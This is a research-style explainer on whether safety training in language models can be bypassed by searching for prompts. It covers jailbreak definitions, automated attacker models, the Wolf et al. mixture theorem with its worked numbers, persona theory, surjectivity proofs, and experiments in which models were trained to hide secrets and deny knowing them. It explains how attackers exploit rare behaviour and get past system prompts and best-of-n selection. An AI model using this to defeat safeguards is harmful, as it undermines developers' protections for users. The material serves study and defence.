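# Can safety training be bypassed by searching for prompts, and can a language model do the searching?

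## Safety training, jailbreaks and automated search

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. They then train it further to act as an assistant. This further training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, or to answer them in a safe form. A jailbreak is a user input that gets the model to produce output its safety training taught it not to give.

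Users wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Researchers now also use a second language model to write prompts, read the replies and try again. Some theorists hold that safety training can never be complete, because a suitable input can make a model produce any behaviour. Some experimenters report that language models can find such inputs by themselves, though either claim could be true without the other.

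### What safety training changes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i | text so far) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, write the output of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in this form. Software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. An exponential is always greater than zero, so in this formula no token ever has a probability of exactly zero. (The software that draws the tokens may discard very unlikely ones, so a token with a tiny probability may never appear in practice after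 a given prompt.)

Safety training shifts these probabilities. One common method, direct preference optimization, uses a list of prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, set out the quantity that the training tries to increase:

margin = log [P(safe) / P₀(safe)] − log [P(unsafe) / P₀(unsafe)]

Here P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. The margin grows when the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one, but the formula doesn't require the unsafe reply's probability to reach zero. The sum covers only the prompts in the list, so the model's behavior on other prompts depends on how well the training generalizes.

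Safety training carries over unevenly to new harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues took three open models of eight to nine billion weights, in versions without their built-in refusals, and trained them on a cleaned set of request-and-response pairs. On three outside collections of harmful requests, the models gave harmful replies 73 to 94% of the time before this training and 2 to 46% of the time after standard training. The trained models still answered 29.7% of requests harmfully when the kind of harm was rare in the training data, compared with 16.5% for well-covered kinds. These were small models with light training, and the publicly released versions, which had their makers' own safety training, already had very low rates on these tests. The gap between rare and well-covered kinds of harm matters more than the overall rates, because an attacker can choose the kinds of request that the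 training data barely covered.

Safety training also affects some parts of a reply more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that current methods take a shortcut by mainly changing the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, where a refusal would begin. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as a known property of current models. Kumar and colleagues found that standard training has some effect later in a reply too. It lowered the log-probability of each token between the 20th and the 100th of an unsafe reply by 3.3 on average, which (in natural logarithms) makes each token about 27 times less likely. With their own variant of the training, which orders the examples from easy to hard, the average reduction was 9.0, so the depth of the effect depends on the training method.

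Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, tested whether models that refuse a question still have the knowledge to answer it. They put survey questions about social values to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a sensitive question, they used the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the survey, the answers inferred from these probabilities scored 0.718, slightly above the 0.690 for answers that models gave freely to sensitive questions. Over three successive stages of training, one model, OLMo-32B, went from refusing 9.3% of questions to 18.6% and then 35.7%, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. Opinions about social norms are very different from knowledge of chemistry,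 but OLMo-32B's remaining answers did not get worse, as they should have if training had erased knowledge.

Developers can also target a model's knowledge directly. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts safety measures by what they modify: refusal training changes outputs, unlearning changes weights, and filtering changes the training data. Unlearning can damage related knowledge. Part of the difficulty is that developers specify how a model learns and not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Safety training has also moved beyond plain refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the older approach as a yes-or-no decision about the user's prompt, which can fail when the user hides a harmful purpose in an innocent-looking request. It proposes training on the safety of the output instead, so that the model helps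 as far as policy allows.

### Jailbreaks, injections and the parties to an attack

The survey *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker takes a harmful request that the target model would refuse and transforms it into another prompt. The target replies to the transformed prompt, and a judge decides whether the reply fulfils the original request. The judge sees the original request, not the transformed prompt, because the transformation may have made the wording unrecognisable. The attacker and the judge may each be a person, a simple rule or another language model.

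Prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking, is text that makes a model break higher-priority instructions, such as those of the company whose application the model serves. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. For example, getting a shop's support assistant to recommend a competitor is prompt injection, but it doesn't involve bypassing safety training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, which the user types, from indirect ones, which are in a web page or document that the model reads while working. Results on injection are evidence about automated attackers in general, but only weaker evidence about safety training.

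An attacker with black-box access sends text and receives the model's output, as any customer does. White-box access also gives the attacker the model's weights and the values inside it as it runs. The distinction isn't always clear in practice. Wallace and colleagues, for example, call their attacker's access black-box, although it often also receives the probabilities of the target's tokens.

Studies usually summarize such tests with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the judge counts at least one of the permitted attempts as a success. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most prohibited requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than isolated successes because whoever finds one can reuse it without searching again.

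### A model that must not name Paris

Suppose a developer trains an assistant never to name Paris. Each training example contains a question about France, a safe reply that avoids the name and an unsafe reply that includes it. In this example, with invented numbers, the model answered a direct question about the capital with the name 98 times in 100 before training and once in 10,000 afterwards. The model must still represent the city somehow, or it could not talk sensibly about French railways or the Revolution.

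Every possible prompt has some probability of producing a reply that contains "Paris". Training has lowered that probability for prompts that resemble the training questions, and by an unknown amount for other prompts. The attacker searches for a prompt where it is still high. Repeating the direct question takes about 10,000 attempts on average to succeed, while a prompt that works one time in ten takes an average of ten. The attacker can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens alone, and so has to use each reply to choose what to try next. If the attacker is a language model, it writes a prompt, the target replies, the judge checks for the word, and the attacker revises the prompt and repeats the loop. White-box access gives the attacker far more information per attempt, because the attacker can see the score of "Paris" rise or fall even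 while the model keeps refusing.

Wang and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to complete factual statements truthfully but forbade it one word. When the forbidden word was the right answer ("California", for the state where the Golden Gate Bridge stands), the odds of that answer fell more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding an irrelevant word. After a thousandfold drop, a model that began at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer would still give it about 9% of the time. The experiment shows how a large relative drop can leave an appreciable chance of the suppressed answer, but the size of the drop does not transfer to safety training, because the suppression came from an instruction. The researchers also traced the suppression to about 35 of the model's 1,057 components, many of which followed crude rules that could misfire because of an irrelevant word elsewhere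 in the prompt.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models, each to give hints about one secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training conversations. Asking for it directly never worked. Prompts written by another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 2.4% of attempts overall, and at least once in ten attempts for 17.5% of the models. The prompts were prepared in advance, so these figures are weak evidence about an attacker that learns from each reply.

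The researchers then gave the hints to another model and asked it to guess the secret word. For 95% of the models trained to keep the secret, it guessed the word at least once in ten tries. The trained models had followed the rule literally but still revealed nearly everything it was meant to protect. The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. If the secret word is "Paris" and the target repeats it from the attacker's own prompt, a judge that looks only for the word will record a success, although the attacker has learned nothing.

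In a later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the same group and other colleagues trained some models to give advice suited to the user's gender while denying that they knew it. The researchers could often recover the user's gender from the models' internal values. But in two of three settings, the best black-box methods worked better, letting a second model identify the secret more than 90% of the time.

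### The model and the system around it

AI companies usually add further protections around the models their customers use, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of accounts for signs of abuse. Together with safety training, these protections make up the system's safeguards. In the Paris example, the developer could add a program that withholds any reply containing the name. A jailbreak might then get the model to say "Paris" but still fail against the system as a whole, because the attacker would never see the reply.

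In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier detects such a request, an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of these protections in Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of approved organisations. The September system card for version 5.1 calls the products "two configurations" of one model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement. An attack that succeeds against one configuration may therefore fail against the other.

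Even without filters, the target of an attack includes more than the model's weights. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the target system to include settings such as the developer's standing instructions and the degree of randomness in drawing tokens. Researchers who test a downloaded model on their own computers are studying safety training in isolation. That is the right set-up for learning whether safety training can be bypassed, but it is a poor guide to what an outsider can get from a commercial service.

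### Four questions

Much disagreement about jailbreaks comes from running together four questions.

One confirmed success shows that a prompt can bypass a given model's safety training for a given request, but failed attempts can't show that no such prompt exists, because there are too many possible prompts to test them all. A general answer requires mathematics, and there is a proof that such prompts exist under certain assumptions about the model. A proof of this kind need not identify the prompt or establish how long it would take to find.

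**Can someone find it with reasonable effort?** The evidence here is the number of queries to the target, the hours of work, the money spent, and how quickly success grows as these increase. For Fable 5, Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks "likely impossible to completely prevent" and aims instead to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. It reported that outside testers, working for rewards, found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. The outside testers' result is some evidence of how hard a universal jailbreak is for them to find, but not of whether one exists.

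Testing whether a language model can find jailbreaks unaided requires controlled experiments in which the attacker model gets a goal and access to the target. The researchers must also report any other help it received, such as human-written examples, a list of known techniques or special training. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared models with human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack, succeeded in far more scenarios. This is strong evidence that a model can do the searching once a company has invested heavily in training it for the task. How well a general-purpose model does against safety training without such preparation is a narrower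 question.

**Is the output accurate enough to be useful?** A model can stop refusing and still give a false answer, such as naming Lyon as the capital of France. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion researchers care about, which they imagine as an ideal expert's verdict, from the judge that stands in for it. A precise criterion is not enough. In their deliberately absurd example, any reply containing the word "hibiscus" counts as undesirable, so a judge could apply the criterion flawlessly and measure nothing of interest. The judge that Kumar and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 replies, which is good evidence that it can tell harmful from harmless text, but not that a set of harmful instructions would work. To find that out, someone with the relevant expertise has to check the content or test what a person could do with it.

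## The probabilistic proof that a rare behaviour can be prompted

If safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, a suitable prompt may make it common again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this claim in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They assumed that a model's output is a blend of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They showed that, however small the bad part's share, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as that part. With plausible numbers, the prompt is only a few sentences long. The proof uses elementary probability. Whether it applies to real models depends on the blend assumption, which is stronger than it looks.

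### Behaviour scores and the two components

Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It uses a function B that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of its next sentence, weighting each possible sentence s by its probability:

B_P(prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × B(s)

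In the Paris example, a sentence that names the city could score −1 and any other sentence +1. A model that names it in one sentence out of 10,000 then has an average score of 0.9998. The attacker wants a prompt that brings the average close to −1.

The score covers only the next sentence, so a prompt that gets one bad sentence from a model may still fail to produce a long, accurate set of instructions. For such cases, Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values in their theorem. They also acknowledge that real behaviours are often ambiguous and hard to score.

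The framework then splits the model's probability distribution in two:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the model's badly behaved component, P₊ is its well-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read any prompt. The model and both components are distributions over whole texts, so generating a text is like tossing a heavily biased coin once and letting either a bad writer or a good writer produce all of it, depending on the result. The model is split this way because a model that imitates training text from many sources is roughly a weighted sum of those sources, which a theorist can sort into a bad group and a good group. On this view, safety training reduces α.

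P₋ has to meet two conditions. It must be distinguishable from P₊, in the sense that its text keeps supplying evidence of which component wrote it. Suppose P₋ has written n sentences and now writes another. The natural logarithm of the ratio

P₋(new sentence | text so far) / P₊(new sentence | text so far)

must exceed some positive number β on average, for every n. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. P₋ must also stay bad. After every possible prompt, its average score must be no higher than some negative number γ.

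### The theorem

A prompt changes the shares of the two components according to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

In a safety-trained model the first factor is tiny. But each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the second factor by about e^β, so a run of such sentences raises the odds exponentially. Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. For any ε greater than zero, there is a prompt of

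(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

The proof has two steps. If P₋ writes texts of n sentences, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) exceeds βn on average, so at least one of those texts must exceed βn too. That text becomes the prompt. The second step limits how far the model's average score can then be from that of P₋. The gap is at most

2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s)

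This is smaller than ε once P₊(s)/P₋(s) falls to αε/4. Each sentence supplies β units of evidence, and reaching that ratio takes ln(4/αε) units, which is the sum of the three logarithms in the theorem.

If ln 1/α = 20, the bad component starts with a share of about two in a billion. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the sufficient length is (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.7 sentences. If better safety training makes α a million times smaller, ln 1/α rises by 13.8, so the sufficient length grows by only 13.8/5, or about 2.8 sentences. The table shows the bad component's share in both cases, assuming that each sentence of the prompt multiplies the component's odds by exactly e⁵, or about 148.

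| Sentences in the prompt | Share of P₋ with ln 1/α = 20 | Share of P₋ with α a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 in a billion | 2 in a million billion |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7 in a billion |
| 4 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 2.2% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The change is sudden. With the larger α, the model behaves well 99% of the time after three bad sentences but almost never after five. Someone who tested it with prompts of up to three sentences would find very little wrong.

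The formula gives a prompt length that is guaranteed to be enough, but much shorter prompts may also work. The guaranteed length grows as α shrinks, yet a one-sentence jailbreak could still exist for every value of α. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the "silver lining" that Wolf and colleagues see in it, which is that a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt and so might be protected by a limit on prompt length.

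Two further results make the guarantee more robust. The first shows how common such prompts are among the texts that P₋ would write. Let σ² be an upper limit on how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence. If σ is about a third of β, as in one of the experiments described below, a ten-sentence text sampled from P₋ in the worked example succeeds with a probability of at least 90%. The second result relaxes the condition on β by letting the evidence per sentence shrink as the text grows, provided that the total still rises without limit. For example, if the evidence per sentence is inversely proportional to the square root of the length, the sufficient length grows with the square of ln 1/α instead of in proportion to ln 1/α.

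### System prompts, conversations and best-of-n selection

Developers usually place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's text. In the mixture, well-behaved text at the start is evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh it. Wolf and colleagues proved that the sufficient length then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. If β′ is the most evidence that a well-behaved sentence supplies on average, a system prompt of m sentences adds

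(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

sentences, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With their estimates for one behaviour (β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35) and δ = 0.1, a system prompt of ten sentences adds 19.5. The proof treats the system prompt as a random sample from P₊, however. A developer chooses the wording deliberately and may find instructions that carry far more evidence than a typical well-behaved sentence.

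In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it reads. If a user opens with a blunt request and the model refuses, the refusal counts as evidence for P₊ and makes the next request harder. The user therefore needs more text in total than with a single prompt, and the extra amount grows with the length of the model's replies. However, the user can spread that text over many turns and keep each message fairly short.

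Another protection is best-of-n selection, in which the system draws n replies and returns the one that scores best. Even with a perfect scoring function, this adds only (ln n)/β sentences to the sufficient length. With β = 5, choosing the best of 100 replies adds about 0.9 of a sentence. A bad reply gets through only if all 100 are bad, but a slightly longer prompt can push the bad component's share so close to 1 that all 100 come from it. (An attacker who repeats an unchanged request and keeps the worst reply benefits from chance in the opposite direction.)

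### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies people prefer. Nobody knows how to extract the true components of such a model, so the researchers built stand-ins. For each of two behaviours, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", they took statements showing its bad side from an existing collection and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them until it produced similar text.

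To estimate β, the researchers used the bad copy as P₋ and the unmodified chat model as P₊. The bad copy wrote prompts of various lengths and eight-token continuations, and the researchers compared the probabilities the two models gave each continuation. For agreeableness, β was near 20, which would multiply the odds by about 500 million with every sentence. For anti-immigration, β was roughly half as large.

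The researchers predicted the length of a successful prompt from a separate measurement, using a differently trained bad copy. They gave the chat model and this bad copy increasing amounts of the bad copy's text and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged. If the chat model is a mixture that contains the bad copy, the divergence should start near ln 1/α, fall by β with each sentence and then level off at zero. A line through the first three sentences put ln 1/α at 3 times β, so the chat model's behaviour should change after about three sentences.

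The researchers then generated ten long prompts from the bad copy, sampled 32 replies after each sentence and sorted the replies by hand. After one sentence, all the replies were good. The share of good replies then fell along roughly the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts, and at a similar prompt length. Adding the model's default system prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence.

This is a success for the theory, but the way β was estimated at near 20 gives evidence against a simple reading of it. To measure β, the researchers needed a chat model that would keep behaving well, so they formatted the bad copy's training text in a way the chat model could resist. The chat model kept giving well-behaved replies after reading bad text. A mixture that contained this bad copy could not have done so for long. If P₋ has a share of α, the model must give every text at least α times the probability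 that P₋ gives it, so the total evidence separating P₋ from the whole model can never exceed ln 1/α on average. At 20 units of evidence per sentence, every further sentence that the chat model resisted lowers the largest possible α by another factor of 500 million. The mixture therefore describes how the model responds to bad statements in one format but not to similar statements in another.

When Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, without the chat training, they estimated β at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. They suggest that human-feedback training may lower α while raising β, because it sharpens the contrast between good and bad behaviour. A lower α increases the sufficient prompt length, while a higher β reduces it. If training cut α a millionfold, from e⁻⁵ to about e⁻¹⁹, and raised β from 1.5 to 7.5, then with ε = 0.1 the sufficient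 length would fall from 5.8 sentences to 3.0, even though the bad behaviour would have become far rarer in ordinary use.

The evidence for this conjecture is thin. The bad text for the two models differed in format, so training was not the only difference between the tests. After a single sentence, the pretrained model had begun to give bad replies while the chat model still gave only good ones, so in practice the chat model was harder to mislead. Wolf and colleagues leave the question open.

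### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

The theorem does not show that a prompt exists for every conceivable behaviour of every model. The paper's abstract could be read that way, because it describes the theorem as covering any behaviour that has "a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", and no token's probability is ever exactly zero.

Suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with a probability of one in 10,000, independently of the others. It can produce any bad text, and it writes ten bad sentences in a row with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, but no prompt can make its next sentence more likely to be bad. The theorem does not apply because the model has no bad component with a fixed share. If it had one with a share of α, the persistently bad texts that P₋ writes would together have a probability of about α, however long they were. In this model, their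 probability shrinks towards zero as they get longer, so it eventually falls below any positive α.

One can always split a distribution into two parts, one worse than the other, but it is much harder to find a part that stays bad whatever the prompt. In the Paris example, with the scores given earlier, P₋ would have to name the city in more than half of its sentences even after a page about Japanese cooking, and no guidebook does that. Rudeness fits the theorem better, because a rude writer can be rude about anything. The condition is also somewhat stricter than necessary. The proof uses it only at the prompt it constructs, so it would be enough for P₋ to stay bad after long stretches of its own text.

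The same condition rules out an apparent counterexample, a model that produces a forbidden word 20% of the time when the prompt is empty and never after any other prompt. No prompt raises the word's probability above 20%, but the model doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions because its bad component becomes harmless after any nonempty prompt.

With that defence, the theorem assumes most of what it needs to prove that the prompt exists. If a component stays bad after every prompt, and a prompt can always supply more evidence for it, it is hardly surprising that enough evidence brings out the bad behaviour. The theorem's contribution is to show how slowly the required prompt grows as the behaviour becomes rarer. Making a behaviour a million times rarer lengthens the prompt by only about three sentences, which would be hard to guess without the calculation.

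The coin in the mixture is tossed only once, but a real model may change character partway through a text. Suppose that after each bad sentence there is a 5% chance that the model returns to its usual manner. No prompt can then push the probability of a good next sentence below 5%, so the exact theorem fails, but this would barely hinder an attacker. If the chance of returning were 95%, a long run of bad text would gain the attacker very little. Safety training can therefore work by teaching a model to recover after bad text, which the mixture does not account for.

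### Evidence that models contain personas

The idea that a language model contains many characters also has support outside this proof. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate diverse characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their evidence comes from models' behaviour, how training generalizes, and studies of models' internal workings. On this view, some jailbreaks would work by bringing out a different character.

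In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the idea explains an important part of how current assistants behave. It is unsure whether later training also gives a model goals that belong to no simulated character, and whether models become less persona-like as that training gets longer and more intensive. Either possibility would weaken the case for applying the theorem to current models, since its main experiment used a chat model from 2023.

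Wolf and colleagues looked for the two components in the internal values of earlier LLaMA models. For 100 behaviours, a simple classifier reading those values could tell good statements from bad ones about 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the models represent the difference, but much weaker evidence that their output is a mixture, because a model could recognise bad text perfectly and use that recognition to refuse. The researchers derive an approximate mixture from the separation, but only under a further condition on the relative size of the good and bad parts of the internal values.

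*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. It derives a formula for how a mixture's predictions should change as a prompt supplies more examples of the same behaviour. The formula has separate terms for each component's initial share and for how accurately the model represents what that component would write, so it can distinguish training that makes a behaviour rarer from training that makes the model's representation of it less accurate.

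They began with small models trained on artificial text from five known sources, so the data was a mixture by construction. They fitted the formula to the first 5% of each curve and used it to predict the rest. The average normalised error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for three formulas that do not assume a mixture. They then trained the models further to favour one source. Small amounts of ordinary fine-tuning strongly changed the initial shares but left the models' knowledge of each source mostly intact, as expected from the theorem. Direct preference optimization also changed that knowledge, and all four formulas then fitted less well.

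The results for real models are less decisive. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the mixture formula fitted about as well as the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's later training had lowered the initial share of unsafe behaviour, but prompts containing many examples still restored the behaviour. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models are compatible with the mixture, but say they have not proved that models reason this way. They also suggest that developers may have used too little computing power on later training, relative to pretraining, to change more than the initial shares. If so, heavier training might change the result.

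Because their proof concerns prompts alone, Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control a model's internal values while it runs, such as activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to those values. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a Bayesian account in which the prompt supplies evidence about which behaviour is wanted, while steering changes the initial shares in the mixture. In tests on five kinds of persona, the account predicted the point at which a model's behaviour suddenly changes. If this account is right, steering towards good behaviour acts like a smaller α, and a longer prompt could outweigh it, just as it outweighs safety training in the theorem.

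### Proofs that start from other assumptions

Later theorists have reached similar conclusions by different routes. The closest to the original is in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), which deals with prompts made of example questions and answers. There the sufficient number of examples is

(1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

with λ and Δ in the places of α and β. The proof assumes that the questions are equally likely under a safe and a harmful distribution, so that only the answers supply evidence. Since it relies on much the same split between good and bad, it extends the original theorem without giving it independent support.

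In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) do not use the two components. They divide a prompt into a concept (its subject) and a query (how the request is worded), and the attacker can change only the query. The model answers with whole passages instead of single sentences. A jailbreak succeeds when the total probability of harmful passages reaches a threshold p, which should be small because an attacker who tries about 1/p times can expect one harmful passage. Their theorem gives a minimum probability that a successful query is available to the attacker. This minimum rises with the number of harmful passages relative to safe ones, and with how far the attacker can shift the model's output.

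The theorem assumes that distance, and it also assumes that safety training leaves harmful passages possible. Someone who doubts that prompts can move a well-trained model very far has no reason to accept the conclusion. If training concentrates a model's output deep inside the safe region, the minimum can fall to zero and give no information. Su and colleagues used their analysis to design a modified form of preference training. It lowered the attack success rate, averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, only from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

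*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) includes a proof from mathematical analysis that no single setting of the weights can make a model follow one function exactly on a region of harmful inputs and a different function exactly on a region of benign ones. The proof assumes that all the functions involved are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Two analytic functions that agree throughout a small region must agree everywhere in the connected space around it, so a perfect match on the harmful inputs also fixes the model's behaviour on the benign ones.

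This argument depends heavily on the word "exactly". An analytic function can come arbitrarily close to two different targets on two separate, bounded regions, so the proof rules out a perfectly safe model but not one that is safe for every practical purpose. The proof also treats inputs as points in a continuous space, whereas a user can only type tokens. Surjectivity proofs, which concern whether a network can produce every possible output, likewise avoid the mixture assumption.

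### Protections outside the model

Wolf and colleagues state their result for frozen models, whose weights stay fixed while users send prompts. The theorem therefore covers what such a model writes, not what reaches a user through a company's filters.

Best-of-n selection cannot stop the attack in the theorem because it must return one of the n replies, even when all of them are bad. A filter can return nothing, so if it recognised every bad reply, the user would never see one, whatever share of the model's output came from P₋. Real filters make mistakes, so a theorist could try to treat the model and its filter together as a new distribution with its own bad component. But they would have to prove that this component exists, and the original proof does not show this.

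The prompts in the proof would also be unusually easy for a filter to detect, because they are long runs of text typical of the bad component. An attacker can't simply ask the target for them, since P₋ is hidden inside the model. Wolf and colleagues got their substitute for P₋ by fine-tuning a copy of the target, which required its weights. An attacker with only black-box access to a commercial model would have to get suitable text elsewhere or search for a different kind of prompt.

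## Whether a prompt that exists can be found

The mixture theorem covers only models with a persistently bad component. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) dropped that assumption and proved that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are almost always surjective, however developers train them. A surjective network can produce every possible output, given a suitable input. But the inputs and outputs in their proof are lists of numbers inside the network. A jailbreak has to be text, and an attacker has to find it among an enormous number of alternatives.

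### Why every output vector has an input

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block computes a correction for each vector and adds it. In most modern designs, the block first rescales the incoming vector to a standard length, a step called pre-layer normalisation. The correction depends only on the rescaled vector, so its size is limited even if the original vector is very long.

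The function x + cos x works in the same way, with x as the incoming value and cos x as a correction that always lies between −1 and 1. The correction alone can never equal 5, but the sum does near x = 4.856. The sum is about 3.35 at x = 4 and about 6.96 at x = 6, and it has no jumps, so it must pass through 5 in between. The same argument works for any target y, because the sum is at most y when x = y − 1 and at least y when x = y + 1.

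The proof for vectors follows the same steps. Write LN for the normalisation and f for the rest of the block, so that the block's output is

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Since f is continuous and LN(x) stays within a bounded region, the correction f(LN(x)) has some maximum length M. For a target vector y, define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of that radius around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself maps at least one point to itself. At that point x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = y. In the example, F(x) = 5 − cos x, and the fixed point is 4.856. The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors, and applying it to each block from last to first extends it to a stack of blocks.

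Safety training changes f but leaves it continuous, so the theorem holds before and after training. It also holds for a network with random weights. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that even a function that copies its input is surjective. The theorem therefore can't distinguish a well-trained model from a badly trained one.

Without the added input, the parts of a block can fail to be surjective. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each vector separately, and a common version replaces negative numbers with zero halfway through. If all the weights leading to one output number are positive, that number can never fall below a fixed constant. Attention, which moves information between positions, outputs a weighted average of vectors. Under some weight settings, the weight on a position's own vector shrinks exponentially as that vector gets longer, so a longer input doesn't produce a longer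 output. In both cases, the set of weight settings that fail has positive volume, and training could end up there. Neither plain attention nor the plain MLP is therefore "almost always surjective", which means that any exceptions have zero volume.

### From vectors to typed text

The attacker in the proof chooses every number in the input vectors, but a user types tokens, and the model looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the user can choose among only 32,000 vectors at each position, and the proof gives no reason to think the fixed point is one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems "do not directly apply" to attacks made of prompts.

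In their experiment, they tried to make GPT-2 output 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which the much older model could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. They found input vectors that produced all 45 texts, at about ten seconds per token. When the vectors could be chosen freely, then, the inputs were easy to find as well as certain to exist, but nobody could type them into a chat window.

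A second gap is that the theorem describes a single pass through the network, with an input vector for every output vector, while a chat model writes one token at a time and reads its own output. Jiang and Haghtalab studied a simplified version of this process in their Theorem B.3. The model reads a prompt made of vectors, produces a vector b₁, and then takes b₁ as its next input to produce b₂. Every block adds only a limited correction, so the output at any position lies within some distance C of the input at that position. Since b₁ is the input for b₂, no prompt of any length can make the two vectors differ by more than C. With x + cos x, for example, a first output of 5 means that the second must lie between 4 and 6.

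So the limited correction that made the first theorem work also prevents the theorem from extending to text that a model generates step by step. This doesn't prove that some sentences are unreachable, because a real model converts b₁ into a token and reads back that token's embedding, which may be far from b₁. The theorem also doesn't show whether C is small enough to exclude any pair of tokens an attacker would want.

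### Counting the replies

Counting shows that prompts of a fixed length, made of real tokens, cannot produce every output. If a model decodes deterministically, always choosing the token with the highest score, each prompt has exactly one reply. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, notes that a vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ prompts of n tokens, which can produce at most Vⁿ different replies. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁴⁵ of all twenty-token texts. This limit does not apply to free vectors. By varying a single input vector, Petrov found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, more than all one-token prompts together could produce.

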